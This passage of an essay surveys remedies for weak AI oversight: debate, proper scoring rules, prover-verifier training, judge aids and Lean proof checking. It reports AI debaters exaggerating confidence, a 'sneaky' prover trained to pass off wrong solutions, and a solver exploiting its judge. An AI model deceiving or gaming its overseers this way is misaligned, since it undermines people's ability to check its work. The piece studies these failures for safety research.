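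Developers can easily copy an AI debater by running the same model again from an earlier point in the transcript. Barnes and colleagues had to approximate this with human debaters. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters could replay the debate from the earlier round, which works only if both act in good faith. Barnes and colleagues also designed a version in which a teammate who has seen only the earlier rounds answers the question, but they hadn't tested it when they described it.

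### Making false confidence expensive

Unlike these two rules, a scoring rule can stop an objector from sounding surer than they are, if both sides have to state their confidence as a number. Under the squared-error rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if the claim is true | Penalty if the claim is false |
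|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

If a claim has a probability p of being true and the debater states q, the average penalty is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The objector controls only the first part of the expected penalty, which is zero when the stated confidence q equals p, the actual chance of being right. A scoring rule is called *proper* when honesty gives the best expected score, as it does here. An objector who is right 60% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.24 by saying 60%, but 0.39 by saying 99%. An objector who always says 99% has to be right about three quarters of the time to do better than someone who always says 50%.

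Barnes and Christiano adopted proper scoring because their original debates rewarded exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever was closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Their logarithmic score instead measures how much more probability one debater gave to the true outcome than the other did. Under this score, the dishonest debater gains 0.03 bits when the claim is true but loses 7.6 bits when it is false, an average loss of about 0.12 bits.

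The rules also had to handle claims that depend on each other. An honest debater may know that A and B can't both be true without knowing which is false. If the debater stated 50% for each, a judge who treated them as independent would infer a 25% chance that both are true. The rules therefore let the debater state 50% for A, and then 0% for B if A is true.

The main weakness of scoring rules in oversight is that somebody has to find out whether the claim was true. If the judge's verdict determines the score, the objector does best to predict the verdict. For example, if 60% of judges accept the objection about the trapped air, an objector who knows it is false should still state 60% confidence. Developers could avoid this by mixing in questions with known answers or having experts settle a random sample, as long as debaters can't tell which questions these are.

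A scoring rule that penalizes confident false claims can change what debaters say, but it doesn't change how judges read it. People tend to trust confident wording, so a judge may still believe a liar who says 99.99% over an honest defender who says 98%. For the rule to help, training has to penalize the liar, or judges have to see each debater's past scores.

### Training models to write for a weaker checker

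A defender could also make the explanation easier to check, so that a false objection raises less doubt in the first place. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train models at OpenAI to do this. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and two models of different sizes. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. Training repeats two stages:

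1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They train the prover to convince this verifier. On half of the attempts, at random, they tell the prover to be "helpful" and reward it for convincing, correct solutions. On the other half, they tell it to be "sneaky" and reward it for convincing, wrong ones.

The next verifier also trains on the latest sneaky solutions. If these used a certain style of writing to hide their errors, that style becomes less convincing to the verifier, and the helpful prover has to write so that any error would be visible.

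Kirchner and colleagues then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. They had trained a comparison prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. With the helpful prover, the contractors' speed and accuracy improved from round to round, and by the end its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the untrained model, which made many more mistakes.

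This is encouraging because making solutions easier to check for a small AI model, used in place of a person, also made them easier for people to check. But nobody raised objections to the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers would be better at resisting a false one. The contractors also got worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the experiment may have been flawed. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at writing subtle falsehoods. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using that model to train critics.

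Verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked similarly well. Training became unstable when the verifier used only a ten-thousandth, and solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. The method needs problems with known answers, at least in this form.

The main drawback of prover-verifier training is lower accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness.

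Kim and Lee avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They first train a solver for accuracy, then train a "translator" to rewrite its solutions for a weaker verifier while keeping the same answer. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. A single model trained similarly to Kirchner and colleagues' got only 22.3%. Part of this gap may be because Kim and Lee didn't let the single model reason before writing its proof.

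The translations also became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. A translator that keeps the solver's answer also keeps wrong answers, which made up 43% of the total here. If easy wording makes people believe a claim more, as it did in several psychology experiments, a clear translation of a wrong answer could do harm.

A tidy format doesn't by itself make a solution checkable. When Kenton and colleagues required short numbered steps but didn't train against a sneaky opponent, their solver exploited the judge even sooner. A good translator would have to replace step 6 of the ice-cube solution with something like the jar on the kitchen scale.

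### Helping the judge

Giving judges more time has had poor results, and it can't help much if they don't know what to look for. Barnes and colleagues' judges remained unreliable after an hour on one debate, and Recchia and colleagues' participants did no better than GPT-4 after about 20 minutes of research on each question.

Making people read carefully hasn't been enough either. Liu and colleagues had every participant complete a practice debate with feedback, then spend a minimum time on each turn of the main debate. Participants were still right only slightly more than half the time. Because everyone received this help, we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it.

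Overseers can also choose judges more carefully. Barnes and Christiano found that many online workers were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so they introduced a short test. Judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them. They don't say how much this improved the verdicts. For AI judges, Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge's ability was above a certain level, which suggests that replacing a weak judge may work better than coaching one.

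Checklists are still only a proposal for AI debates. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they vote. They cite work on courtroom judges by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, and say that such measures have made decisions more consistent across judges. But consistent decisions can still be wrong, since judges who all believe that the escaping air lowers the water will all reach the same wrong verdict.

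Liu and colleagues also suggest directing judges towards physical evidence, because across all four stories, judges who cited it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. This is only a correlation, and the advice could backfire in the ice-cube puzzle, where the trapped air is also physical evidence. A better prompt for that judge might be "Which step does this objection deny, and does the solution already answer it?", which would lead the judge to step 6.

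*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a more demanding standard, under which a person accepts an AI's claim only if it passes a set of checks, however persuasive the AI is. Each check has a known maximum chance of passing a false claim. In a made-up example where that chance is 20% and the checks are independent, a false claim would pass three checks at most 0.8% of the time. A judge could apply the same standard to objections. A bare dismissal would then fail because it contains nothing to check, but so would a true objection that the judge has no way to test.

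### Letting a computer check the proof

For some arguments, the judge doesn't have to follow the reasoning. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. It held that one could always walk along the edges from any corner to any other in fairly few steps, at most some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it.

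The OpenAI preprint on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is 57 pages long (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). Few people could check it quickly, so it would normally be easy to dismiss by saying there must be a mistake somewhere. But the proof also exists in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. Sophie Huiberts, who works on this kind of problem, had not looked at the proof but wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*: "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim."

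To check a proof in Lean, a person or an AI model first writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, including definitions of terms such as "polytope". They then write the proof in enough detail for every inference to follow from the definitions, the accepted axioms or earlier results. Finally, a small program called the kernel checks each inference and rejects the proof if any fails. Confidence, tone and length don't affect the result, so an objector who still thinks the proof is wrong has to dispute the axioms, the definitions or Lean itself.

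People still have to check that the formal theorem means what its readers think it means, as Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out about another of OpenAI's proofs. The paper around a theorem may also claim more than the theorem does. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns shapes that resemble a four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem, which disproves the conjecture by giving one counterexample. The papers also claim infinitely many counterexamples, and a reader could wrongly assume that Lean had checked this too.

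Many proofs have no formal version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's results in computer science and related fields as of October, marks which of its proofs have one and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

A proof checker also can't show whether a theorem is useful in practice. The Hirsch result rules out a fast version of the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, if the method can only move from corner to corner. Huiberts argues that this has little practical relevance, because the software people use takes shortcuts that the theorem doesn't cover. Someone could accept the proof and still make a false claim about that software, and Lean wouldn't help refute it.

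The ice-cube puzzle has the same difficulty, because the premises have to come from physics. If they ignore the air altogether, Lean can verify that the level stays the same. If they include the weight of the bubble's air but not the lift from the room air, Lean can verify that the level falls by about half a drop. If they include both, Lean can verify that it rises by about a fifth of a drop. Formalising the argument would still help, because the objector would have to state the premise that leaves out the lift, and the defender could then attack it.

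### Where one fix feeds another problem

Developers who penalised long answers have already seen a model become more confident and less accurate. Other remedies could have similar side effects. The table also includes the word limits that stopped the critics in Kenton and colleagues' study from winning nearly every case, the style control used on leaderboards, explanations that argue both for and against an answer, and votes by several judges.

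| Remedy | Cause it treats | Evidence so far | What it may make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific objections, narrowed to one claim | Dismissing takes less effort than explaining | Worked examples, no reported success rate | Long arguments with hidden errors win if the critic can't find the flaw |
| Cross-examination | Vague claims that change their meaning | Researchers' impressions | Judges may take an honest slip for a lie |
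| Proper scoring | Debaters gain by exaggerating their confidence | Mathematical proof of the incentive | Honest hedging loses the trust of judges who value confidence |
| Writing for a weaker checker | Correct explanations are hard to follow | Timed tests with people, but no objector | Wrong answers also become easier to believe |
| More time and research | Judges decide before they understand | Poor results with people | People grow more confident in an AI's wrong answers |
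| Checklists and evidence prompts | Judges look at the wrong things | Untested in AI debates | Judges make the same mistake more consistently |
| Proof checker | Long arguments are hard to trust | Works for formal mathematics | People trust claims that the checker never examined |
| Word limits for critics | AI judges favour long critiques | Helped in training with an AI judge | Critics have no room to explain subtle errors |
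| Style control | Voters favour long, formatted answers | Changes leaderboard rankings | Good answers lose credit for useful detail |
| Arguments for and against | Readers hear only one side | Small, uncertain gains with people | Correct answers face false objections they would otherwise have avoided |
| Votes by several judges | Random mistakes by individuals | Some gains with people | Mistakes that most judges share become more likely to win |
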